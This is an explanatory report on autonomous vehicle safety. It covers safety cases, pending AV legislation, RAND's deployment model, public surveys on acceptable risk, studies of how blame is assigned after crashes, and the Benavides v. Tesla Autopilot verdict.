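The first three rows resemble Waymo's traffic-rules criterion, which covers how the law is interpreted, the scores needed to pass groups of scenarios, and targets such as success rates per encounter. The fourth row resembles Waymo's monitoring criterion, under which the company can suspend service.

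Suppose the company has records of 3,000 encounters without a failure. By the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths, this shows with 95 percent confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. At close to that rate, a fleet that met 5,000 stopped buses a week could still pass five of them illegally. The company would therefore have to set a stricter target as the fleet grew. The calculation also assumes that the recorded encounters are typical. If most of them took place on sunny afternoons in Phoenix, they are weak evidence of how the car performs on dark winter mornings in Atlanta.

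Suppose a bus camera records one of the cars driving past while the bus's lights are flashing, and nobody is hurt. If the company claimed that its cars always stop, the claim is false. If it claimed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, this failure does not refute the claim, but one failure in 3,000 encounters supports only an upper limit of about 1 in 630.

The cause matters more than the new number. If a remote worker gave the wrong instruction, the third row has failed, and the company can retrain the staff or stop letting them overrule the lights. If the car never recognized the bus and so never logged the failure, the problem is worse, because the "3,000 encounters without a failure" came from the same logs, which may also have missed other buses and failures. The company would have to recount with an independent source, such as cameras on the buses.

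A software fix restores the claim only after new tests that include the scene that caused the failure. If the car then passes another school bus, the company also has to doubt its ability to diagnose and repair mistakes, which every other branch of the safety case relies on. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) mentions the repeated school-bus failures of Waymo's cars among the reasons for new federal rules. Such repeated failures therefore count for more in a safety case than in a crash rate.

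### Looking for evidence that agrees

A safety case is also an attempt to persuade, since its writers order the steps to lead the reader to the conclusion they want. But because the steps are explicit, an opponent can accept 199 of 200 claims and show that a flaw in the remaining one leaves the conclusion unsupported. An advertisement about terrible human drivers is much harder to challenge this way. An argument becomes more credible when capable opponents have tried and failed to refute it, so a safety case that only friendly readers see loses most of this advantage.

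The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that the system is safe, and so tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued this for years, and thinks engineers learn more by looking for ways a system could be unsafe. Favarò and colleagues cite her 2020 paper on the subject in their account of Waymo's method, and accept that safety cases naturally tend toward this bias. They also accept that her criticism of tree diagrams, which can encourage this bias, may apply to Waymo's tables.

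The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. He also reported that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. An independent adviser had endorsed the work without examining it properly.

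An AV company with a good crash record could make the same mistake. Waymo's record is strong evidence about common kinds of crashes but little evidence about a hazard that might appear once in a billion miles. Engineers who already believe their cars are safe may not look hard for such a hazard.

Defenders of safety cases answer that the method can require authors to search for doubts and have someone else check the result. Waymo tries to bring out doubts by including columns for limitations and counterarguments. It also separates the people who write its safety case from those who run its tests, and has another reviewer look for bias, but all of them work inside the company. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, hires a third party to assess its argument and evidence. UL 4600 also provides for independent assessment.

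Outside assessment is better than none, but the case of the Nimrod's adviser shows that formal independence is not enough. An assessor also needs the time and expertise to find problems, access to the raw evidence, and the freedom to report bad news to someone other than the client. If a company publishes only the fact that an assessment took place, the public cannot judge whether the assessor had any of these.

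### What companies publish

Waymo has published its methods, its twelve criteria, its approval process and its crash data, but not the safety case itself. Favarò and colleagues called their 2023 paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the tables it describes link to internal evidence. The 2025 paper also leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, though Waymo has discussed targets for some methods elsewhere. Waymo says this is more detail than any other AV company had shared, which may well be true. Engineers elsewhere can use the published material to criticize the method, but they can't check whether a particular release passed.

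Aurora has put its framework of claims online, so anyone can look for a missing claim. But the public cannot inspect the evidence, which the company says includes thousands of items.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full cybersecurity analysis would help attackers, and test results and designs could help competitors. But a company could still publish its target for stopping at school buses, its result and its unresolved doubts. Without such results, outsiders can judge little beyond the quality of the company's argument, and Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

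### What the law requires

Regulators can demand safety information that the public can't see. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, international rules require a safety argument before an AV can get type approval, the official permission to market a model. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines two such rules, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. The review finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

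Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes careless or incompetent. The Act leaves much of the approval process to later regulations. The statement of safety that California required from manufacturers in 2024 contained the top claim of a safety case but not the argument supporting it.

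The most detailed proposal in Congress for passenger vehicles is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February of that year. It would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operating conditions, the hazard analyses and the company's acceptance criteria. It would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies, including responding to emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn these requirements into a safety standard, with a separate safety case for each version of the system.

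Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and have to show them to NHTSA only on request, according to a Smart Cities Dive report on an earlier draft. Waymo had proposed self-certification as a first step in 2021. Manufacturers already certify that their vehicles meet US federal standards, and NHTSA checks some of them later. But two experts can disagree about the same safety case, whereas a braking test should give the same result whoever runs it.

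The bill would also prevent a state from banning the sale of an automated driving system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case with the required contents, even if NHTSA had never asked to see it. States would keep their power over traffic laws, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue. Their lawyers might be the first people to read the safety case with an interest in discrediting it.

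A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the committee had not reached bipartisan agreement by mid-June. In May, a different committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring a safety case for driverless trucks.

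The two bills would require different arguments. The truck manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one, which is close to positive risk balance, while the car manufacturer would have to show absence of unreasonable risk. A truck that crashed less often than human drivers but kept failing to stop for school buses might meet the first requirement, depending on how the department wrote the standard, but it should not meet the second.

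NHTSA is also working on an alternative that depends less on argument. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Officials hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. A school-bus test would be easy for outsiders to understand and repeat, and a company could not pass it by writing a good argument. But it would cover only the situations tested, so a company would still need a safety case to explain why the car can handle the low sun, the hidden lights and the mistaken remote worker.

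## How safe people say a driverless car must be

A car can meet a regulator's standard and still fail to attract passengers, who have their own standards. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument for a lenient standard, that waiting for nearly perfect AVs would lead to more deaths. When psychologists asked people how safe a driverless car would have to be before they rode in it, most wanted a much safer car than that standard would guarantee.

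### RAND's case against waiting

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that projects road deaths year by year, with and without AVs. The user enters how fast total driving grows, how much human-driven cars improve, when AVs arrive and how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model does not forecast any of these inputs. Put simply, the lives saved in a year are the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, multiplied by the share of driving that AVs do and by their safety advantage. Extra travel reduces the saving.

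*The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare allowing AVs once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any conditions tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined.

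| | Allow at 10 percent safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| AVs go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| AVs become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| AVs drive 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, the early cars become nearly perfect only five years sooner. Much of the difference comes about because people take decades to replace their cars, and they start doing so 20 years earlier under the lenient policy.

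The result depends most on whether AVs can improve quickly without wide deployment. If they can, waiting does about as well as early release. Kalra and Groves thought such quick improvement implausible, because the software learns from driving on varied roads and test fleets were small. Waymo's record makes it more plausible, because its cars already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers when the fleet was small. But that record comes from city streets, and Waymo's record on deaths is still unsettled.

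A regulator would also struggle to apply the lenient policy. Detecting a 10 percent difference in deaths takes billions of miles of driving, which a company can't do before release. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The model has no input for public anger, though a user could imitate it by slowing the spread of AVs. If AVs that were 10 percent safer than average did a tenth of American driving, human drivers would have about 3,660 deaths a year over those miles at the 2025 death rate, and the AVs would have about 3,300. Allowing the AVs would save about 370 lives a year, but nobody could identify the people saved, while thousands of deaths would involve driverless cars. Kalra accepted that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better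 than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an AV developer, and said this had no influence on the work.) Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects more broadly that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

### What people said they would ride in

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

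For the first study, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 1,745 gave complete answers. Half were asked about riding in a self-driving car, and half about riding with a driver whose safety Uber or Lyft had measured. Each person marked the minimum safety they would require on a slider, where 0 meant the accident rate of an average driver, 50 meant half that rate, and 100 meant no accidents. Only 11 percent would ride in an AV that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

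The researchers also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. The median answer was 66 percent. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded a safer AV, and this self-rating predicted the level of safety they demanded better than age or gender did.

The 11 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had avoided the awkward arithmetic and treated the slider as a ranking of drivers. On that reading, "10 percent" meant a car safer than only the worst tenth of drivers, and it would be strange to accept a ride in one.

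The second study, with 896 Americans, therefore used rankings openly. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. Respondents also set a higher minimum ranking for an AV than for a human driver, except at the very bottom of the scale, where 19 people would ride in an AV that ranked among the worst drivers in the country and only one would accept such a human driver. The researchers guessed that the 19 were enthusiasts.

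The third study tested whether correcting people's opinion of their own driving would make them less demanding. In May 2018, two months after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the researchers recruited 1,925 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Half of them first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. This group rated their own driving at about 61 on average, against 73 for the rest. They also set a lower minimum safety level for a human driver, but their minimum for an AV was not detectably lower. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and an AV to be safer than 79 percent.

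### Two reasons the bar is high

Most people rate themselves above average on many skills, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. This effect raises the level of safety people demand from a driverless car, because a driver who expects to avoid two-thirds of ordinary accidents would see a car that avoids only 10 percent of them as less safe than their own driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites research finding that Americans prefer less automation for themselves than for others because they think highly of their own driving.

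Some of this confidence is justified. If a minority of drivers causes a large share of the crashes, most drivers are safer than the average. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, so a car 10 percent safer than average would have about twice the death rate of unimpaired drivers. A sober, attentive driver would therefore be right to refuse to switch to that car. The rankings in the second study are clearer evidence of error, because only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver.

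But the third study casts doubt on how much self-ratings matter. If people demanded very safe AVs because they overrated their own driving, lowering their self-ratings should have lowered the demand. The two answers may be linked for another reason, such as a habit of marking every slider near the top. Shariff and colleagues concluded that making people doubt their own driving may not be an effective way to make AVs more attractive.

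Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm that performs as well as or better than a human. Earlier experiments found it in predictions of student performance and in medical diagnosis, and people tend to be more averse when they feel they have less control over the machine. A passenger in an AV has almost no control, but a taxi passenger doesn't steer either, so control alone may not explain the gap between 79 and 68.

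In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent tested two other explanations, fear and distrust, with 292 students in China and 273 in South Korea. They told each student that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as human drivers are on average. In both countries, students reported more fear of the self-driving car, less trust in it, and less willingness to accept its risks. A statistical analysis linked the lower acceptance of risk to distrust rather than to fear. The Korean study also asked about willingness to ride, for which fear mattered more than distrust.

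Distrust may also explain the results. A person told that a car is as safe as an average driver may doubt the figure and want a higher level of safety as a margin for error. That is sensible when the figure comes from the seller, and none of these experiments can separate this caution from a dislike of machines.

### Four to five times as safe

Another line of research infers a threshold from the risks people accept, instead of asking them to name one. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people in China a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Half judged them as risks of human driving and half as risks of self-driving cars. More people accepted the risk when deaths were rarer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this pattern for each group. For the same share of each group to accept the risk, the death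 rate had to be four to five times lower for self-driving cars than for human driving.

The researchers called this single survey "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* Liu, Wang and Vincent later asked 549 people in South Korea similar questions and analyzed injuries and property damage in both countries.

| Outcome | South Korea | China |
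|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times as safe | 3.5 times as safe |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

They also told 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. These people were about as willing to ride in it as an earlier group had been to ride in an ordinary taxi, though they were still more afraid of it. This fits the estimate of four to five times, but the researchers tested only that multiple, so a taxi twice as safe might have been enough.

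Waymo already meets this standard on injuries, since its reported 82 percent reduction makes it more than five times as safe as its human benchmark.

The same surveys show that such answers are not a literal limit on what people will accept. Half of the Korean respondents said they would accept the risk of human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of the real one. In China the figure was about one-ninetieth. Yet people in both countries ride in cars every day at the real rate. Comparing the answers for human-driven and driverless cars is more informative than either absolute number, because respondents probably overstate the safety they require of both.

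### A lower bar in Britain

More recent British surveys found people much more willing to accept AVs. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use AVs of differing safety relative to a "competent and careful" human driver, the standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 3.7 percent would use an AV that was slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8 percent one that was as safe, and 56.5 percent one that was slightly safer. About three in four would use one that was much safer.

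National differences or the years between the surveys may explain some of the large gap between 56.5 percent and 11 percent, but the wording probably explains more. "Slightly safer" is easy to understand, while a person using the American slider had to choose its extreme end to accept an AV as safe as an ordinary driver. In both studies, most people would still refuse an AV that was only as safe as the human in the comparison.

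People set a similar standard when they had time to discuss it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most rejected the average driver as the benchmark, and they accepted "careful and competent" only once they understood that it meant a higher standard. One person, drawing a comparison with surgeons, argued that automated systems should do better than people. Another thought AVs deserved some of the leniency that human drivers get after an accident.

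The workshop participants seldom thought in crash rates. They described a good driver as one who anticipates hazards, follows the rules and considers other people, which is closer to a list of claims in a safety case than to a percentage. They trusted independent certification and real-world results most, and explicitly distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. A survey that offers only a percentage misses both what they valued in a driver and whose evidence they trusted. The workshops were not a representative poll, but they suggest that a safety threshold means little to people until they know who measured the car against it.

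Another weakness of hypothetical questions is that almost none of the respondents had ridden in an AV. Passengers took about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, and a British trial reported by Cities Today found that riders had a higher opinion of AV safety after a ride. This ridership is still compatible with the surveys because passengers are volunteers. Even if only 11 percent of California's roughly 30 million adults were willing to ride, that would be more than three million people, enough to account for those rides.

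### Is it a mistake to lead with safety?

Shariff and colleagues concluded that companies may be wrong to sell AVs mainly on safety, and gave five reasons. One is that companies overpromise when they use the human-error figure to claim that AVs will cut deaths by 90 to 94 percent. Another is that nobody can check that claim until AVs have driven enormous distances, which requires the public to adopt them first. Both were strong objections to the forecasts of 2018 but are much weaker against a measured reduction in injuries.

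A third reason is that safety promises may make each death look worse. New kinds of crashes attract heavy coverage, and people judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example. Shariff and colleagues thought that betrayal aversion, a strong reaction to harm caused by something meant to protect, could add to this effect. In experiments published in 2003, Koehler and Gershoff found that people awarded fire victims punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, if a smoke alarm had caused the fire than if a refrigerator had.

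Koehler and Gershoff also offered people a choice of two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of failing. The other had a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first. Among 10,000 people, it would leave about 200 unprotected, while the vaccine they rejected would leave about 100 unprotected and harm about one.

By this logic, an AV is more like the smoke alarm if it is advertised as a lifesaver and more like the refrigerator if it is advertised as a convenient taxi. The vaccine result also suggests that some people would refuse a car that lowered their total risk if it could kill them in a new way. But neither experiment involved a driverless car, and passengers might feel betrayed by any taxi that injured them, however it was advertised.

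The researchers also thought that safety promises win few people over, since even extreme ones left many respondents unwilling to ride. The British evidence contradicts this. In a February 2025 survey, Suraci reports, support for introducing AVs widely almost doubled when people considered a 10 percent cut in deaths and serious injuries instead of no change. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that even a 5 percent cut raised support from under half to nearly three-quarters. But respondents assumed the cut was real, whereas a company has to convince people of it. The surveys also came from DeepSafe, a government-funded project to advance AVs. DG Cities' *DeepSafe awarded £2m to unlock next phase* lists the project's partners as technology specialists and Imperial College London.

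Suraci suggests telling the public how dangerous human driving is, because 92 percent of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Rafe and Das's analysis of a national Pew Research Center survey of Americans gives a reason to doubt that this would help. People who worried more about dangerous driving in their area rated AI slightly better as a driver than others did, but they were also warier of AI in general, which lowered their rating, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show what a campaign would do, but it offers little support for advertisements like Cruise's "Humans are terrible drivers".

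The last reason is that companies leave out relief from the commute when they talk about safety. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash was about 1 in 570, and most people think their own risk is lower. Americans also spend nearly an hour a day commuting, and many dislike it. Shariff and colleagues thought relief from the commute might attract more passengers than a small reduction in an already small risk. A company could advertise that relief and still publish its crash rates for regulators and anyone else who wants to check them.

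## How people assign blame after a crash

People answering surveys about safety thresholds have to think in crash rates, but a news story describes one crash. Koopman thinks readers of such a story ask whether they would have avoided the crash themselves, and blame the company whenever they think they would have. Most people rate their own driving above average, and almost any crash looks avoidable in hindsight. The company gets almost no credit for the crashes its cars avoided.

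To show how little average safety figures might help, Koopman imagines robotaxis that are 1,000 times safer than human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40. All 40 deaths are horrific, and in each the car does something that would look like attempted murder if a person did it. He thinks this outcome unlikely and concedes that the benefit might still justify the cars, but a company that had argued only from averages would be vulnerable. His real example is the Cruise crash of 2023, in which he counts five things the robotaxi did badly. He guesses that people would find it hardest to forgive the robotaxi for driving off with a pedestrian trapped underneath, which no reasonable driver would have done.

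Koopman offers this as a prediction, without data. Researchers can test two of its claims: that people imagine a human in the car's place, and that a good safety record does not protect the car from blame. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second.

### Crashes the AV did not cause

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied crashes in which the AV was not at fault. According to the summary in PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people first notice that the occupant was not in control. They then imagine the occupant driving and conclude that he or she would have done more to prevent the crash. From this they infer that the technology stopped the occupant from acting in his or her own interest, and so hold the AV company more liable than they would hold a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car. People who distrust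 AVs are more likely to reason this way.

This is close to what Koopman predicted, and it affects more crashes than his examples suggest. Other people cause most of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars are in. If the public blames the AV for even some of those, a company can't avoid blame by making its cars drive well. But the reasoning De Freitas and colleagues describe begins with an occupant who could have taken over. Robotaxis often drive empty, and it is unclear whether people would imagine a better driver in a car with nobody in it.

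The legal scholar Marchant (2020) expects that after almost any crash, lawyers may be able to argue that the AV should have detected the danger and avoided it. Manufacturers' liability could then grow even as crashes become rarer. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, and lawyers can plausibly blame a carmaker for 2 of them. If AVs doing the same driving have 20 crashes, and lawyers can plausibly blame the manufacturer for 10, crashes fall by 80% but the manufacturer could face five times as many claims.

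### The same crash with two kinds of driver

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people blame an AV more than a person for identical behavior. The researchers recruited 206 British adults online and showed each of them six traffic scenarios. In one, a car is driving slowly past parked cars when a child runs out, and the car swerves. Each scenario had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. Half of the participants read that the driver was an advanced autonomous system, and the other half read that it was an experienced human. Both drivers were described as having an impeccable safety record.

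In five of the six scenarios, participants blamed the AV more than the human, and they trusted it less afterwards. The effect was modest, as the type of driver explained about 4 percent of the variation in blame. Participants blamed the AV more only if there was a collision.

The exception was a scenario with a bus, in which participants blamed the human more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver, but not a machine, to realize that passengers who have just left a bus may cross the road. They tested this on another 200 people with four scenarios, each presented with and without a sign of danger. In one, a pedestrian at the curb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backward into the traffic. Participants blamed the human more when there was a warning and the AV more when there was none. The evidence for this reversal is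 weaker than for the main result, since the effect accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation and was only narrowly statistically significant.

Participants therefore seem to have judged each kind of driver by what it ought to manage, expecting quick reactions from a machine and foresight from a person. Koopman's criterion implies that a robotaxi will fare worst in a crash that any human would have seen coming, but these participants were harder on the human in such crashes. The two views are partly compatible, because participants generally assigned more blame when there was a warning. A robotaxi may get more blame for a foreseeable crash than for a sudden one, and still get less than a person would. Participants were lenient because they expected little foresight from the software, so a company that persuades the public its cars anticipate danger may lose that leniency.

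Participants blamed the AV more than the human driver even when the AV had an impeccable record, which supports Koopman. However, the human driver's record was also impeccable, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be somewhat more lenient toward an AV with a much better record than a person's. People may also give the car credit for a crash they can see it avoid, since participants in the second experiment tended to blame the human more than the AV after near misses.

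Participants also blamed some third parties, such as the bus driver, less when an AV was involved than when a human was driving. Koopman says the industry's current strategy is to blame anyone it can but itself. This result, though small, suggests that the strategy may work less well for an AV company than for a human driver.

Participants' prior attitudes toward AVs strongly predicted how much they trusted the AV after a crash, but not how much they blamed it. This seems to conflict with the finding that distrust makes people hold AV companies liable. The Cardiff researchers suggest that fault may have been too clear in their scenarios for attitudes to matter. People judging an AV that had done nothing wrong may have relied more on their attitudes.

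In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied maneuvers that bend the rules, such as straddling a solid line to let an ambulance pass. In three experiments, an AV or a human driver either made such a maneuver or declined to, with various consequences. Participants blamed the AV more than the human for the same illegal maneuver, and trusted it less. If the maneuver was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Seeing an AV make such a maneuver could also raise or lower people's general acceptance of AVs, depending on the outcome.

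A car that never crosses a solid line may hold up an ambulance, a kind of failure that firefighters and police have complained about. But if a car crosses the line to make way and hits someone, the company will probably get more blame than a human driver would for the same decision. A company that wants its cars to use discretion would do well to agree with regulators beforehand on when this is allowed.

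### What trial judges decided

Unlike lay people's ratings, a judge's decision can directly cost a company money. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada. Nearly all were trial judges, and probably more than 90 percent of those attending took part. In each case, a taxi had hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building interfered with either the human driver's vision or the self-driving car's sensors. The judges read that the same taxi company ran both kinds of car and that the two had similar accident rates.

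In the version about fault, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Of the 531 judges who received it, 518 answered. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 percent of the fault when it was self-driving and 43 percent when a human drove it. In the three states where these judges sat, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. If the pedestrian's losses were $10,000, a judge who put 52 percent of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, and one who put 43 percent on it would award nothing. Among judges whose version had the self-driving taxi, 67 percent assigned it at least half of the fault, compared with 51 percent of those whose version had a human driver.

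The size of the gap depended on the human driver's name. Some judges read that the taxi driver was named Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. They assigned 39 percent of the fault to Brad, 43 percent to DeShawn and 47 percent to Bonnie. Bonnie's share was not statistically distinguishable from the self-driving car's, so judges apparently held a female taxi driver to nearly the same standard as the car.

A judge could defend treating the AV more strictly on fault. Glare that disrupts one car's sensors may disrupt those of every car in the fleet, and engineers can prepare for it, while a driver has only a moment to react. The results on damages are harder to defend, because the taxi company had already accepted full liability and the judges decided only what the pedestrian's pain and suffering were worth. For the same injury, the average award was $330,000 when the car was self-driving and $256,000 when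 a person was driving. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 either way. The clearest difference was in awards of nothing, which 13 percent of judges gave when a person was driving and 6 percent gave when the car was self-driving. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information.

Because the accident rates were similar, the judges study, like the Cardiff study, cannot show how a large safety advantage would affect blame. A judge who learned that the self-driving taxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes might be more lenient, or might think the figure irrelevant to whether the car in a particular crash should have stopped.

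### When a person shares the driving

Experiments on cars that a human and a machine drive together have found the opposite bias. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup that could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both erred, with the main driver failing to swerve and the backup failing to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

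The table gives the average blame, out of 100, that participants assigned to the machine or its maker when every driver in the car had erred. The first experiment had 786 participants and the second had 779. Each participant saw only one type of car.

| Main driver | Backup | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | Not tested |
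| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the first two experiments, participants blamed the machine 11 to 27 points less when it had a human partner, although it behaved no better. They blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. This gap was about 11 points when the crash appeared in a realistic newspaper article, and less than 3 points when YouGov showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The effect may therefore be small among the general public.

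Peng Liu and Yong Du's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis) reports the seemingly contradictory finding that people blamed a partly automated car and its manufacturer more than the human driver. The Cardiff team points out that participants judged crashes for which either the automation or the person was solely responsible, so nobody else could share the blame. The automation was also described as having "malfunctioned", while the human was merely inattentive.

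The results fit together fairly well if people look for someone who could have acted. When a human was at the controls and failed, people blame the machine less. When the machine drives alone, it gets most of the blame, and people blame it more if an occupant never had control. Occupants still get some blame. Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people in China and South Korea held riders in driverless cars more responsible for a crash than taxi passengers. Participants expected the riders to foresee what might follow from choosing such a car, though they did not think the riders had more control.

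Awad and Levine saw the same pattern in public reactions to real crashes. After a driver died using Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company said that neither he nor the software had detected a white trailer against a bright sky. The press focused on the driver, and a rumor spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. Awad and Levine concluded that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both human and machine had erred, and that federal safety rules might have to put pressure on manufacturers instead. Six years after their paper appeared, a Miami jury decided a case of almost exactly this kind.

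### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that support both sides of the case.

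McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the car's 45 mph limit for such roads and taking it to 62 mph. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had watched the road, and that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on.

But the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian without sounding an alert or braking. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because the driver was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

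Before the trial, Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the jury cleared Tesla because the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case was also the one suing, but Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they would have received nothing from Tesla if the jury had put all the blame on McGee.

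In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The defense law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

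The jury held the human driver twice as responsible as the company, which agrees with Awad and Levine's experiments. But their prediction that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers was wrong in this case, because more than four-fifths of the award is punitive damages, which ratings of blame don't measure. A robotaxi company would owe more compensation than Tesla, because it has no human driver like McGee to bear part of the losses. If Tesla's $42.6 million was a 33 percent share, the full losses were about $129 million.

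### What advertising had to do with it

Marchant had predicted that jurors would be especially harsh on AVs that hurt people after their makers had promised greater safety, leading to larger and more frequent punitive damages. Tesla's case involved driver assistance, but the plaintiffs could cite many of the company's promises. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk had told a TED audience in 2017 that owners could be sleeping in their moving cars in about two years.

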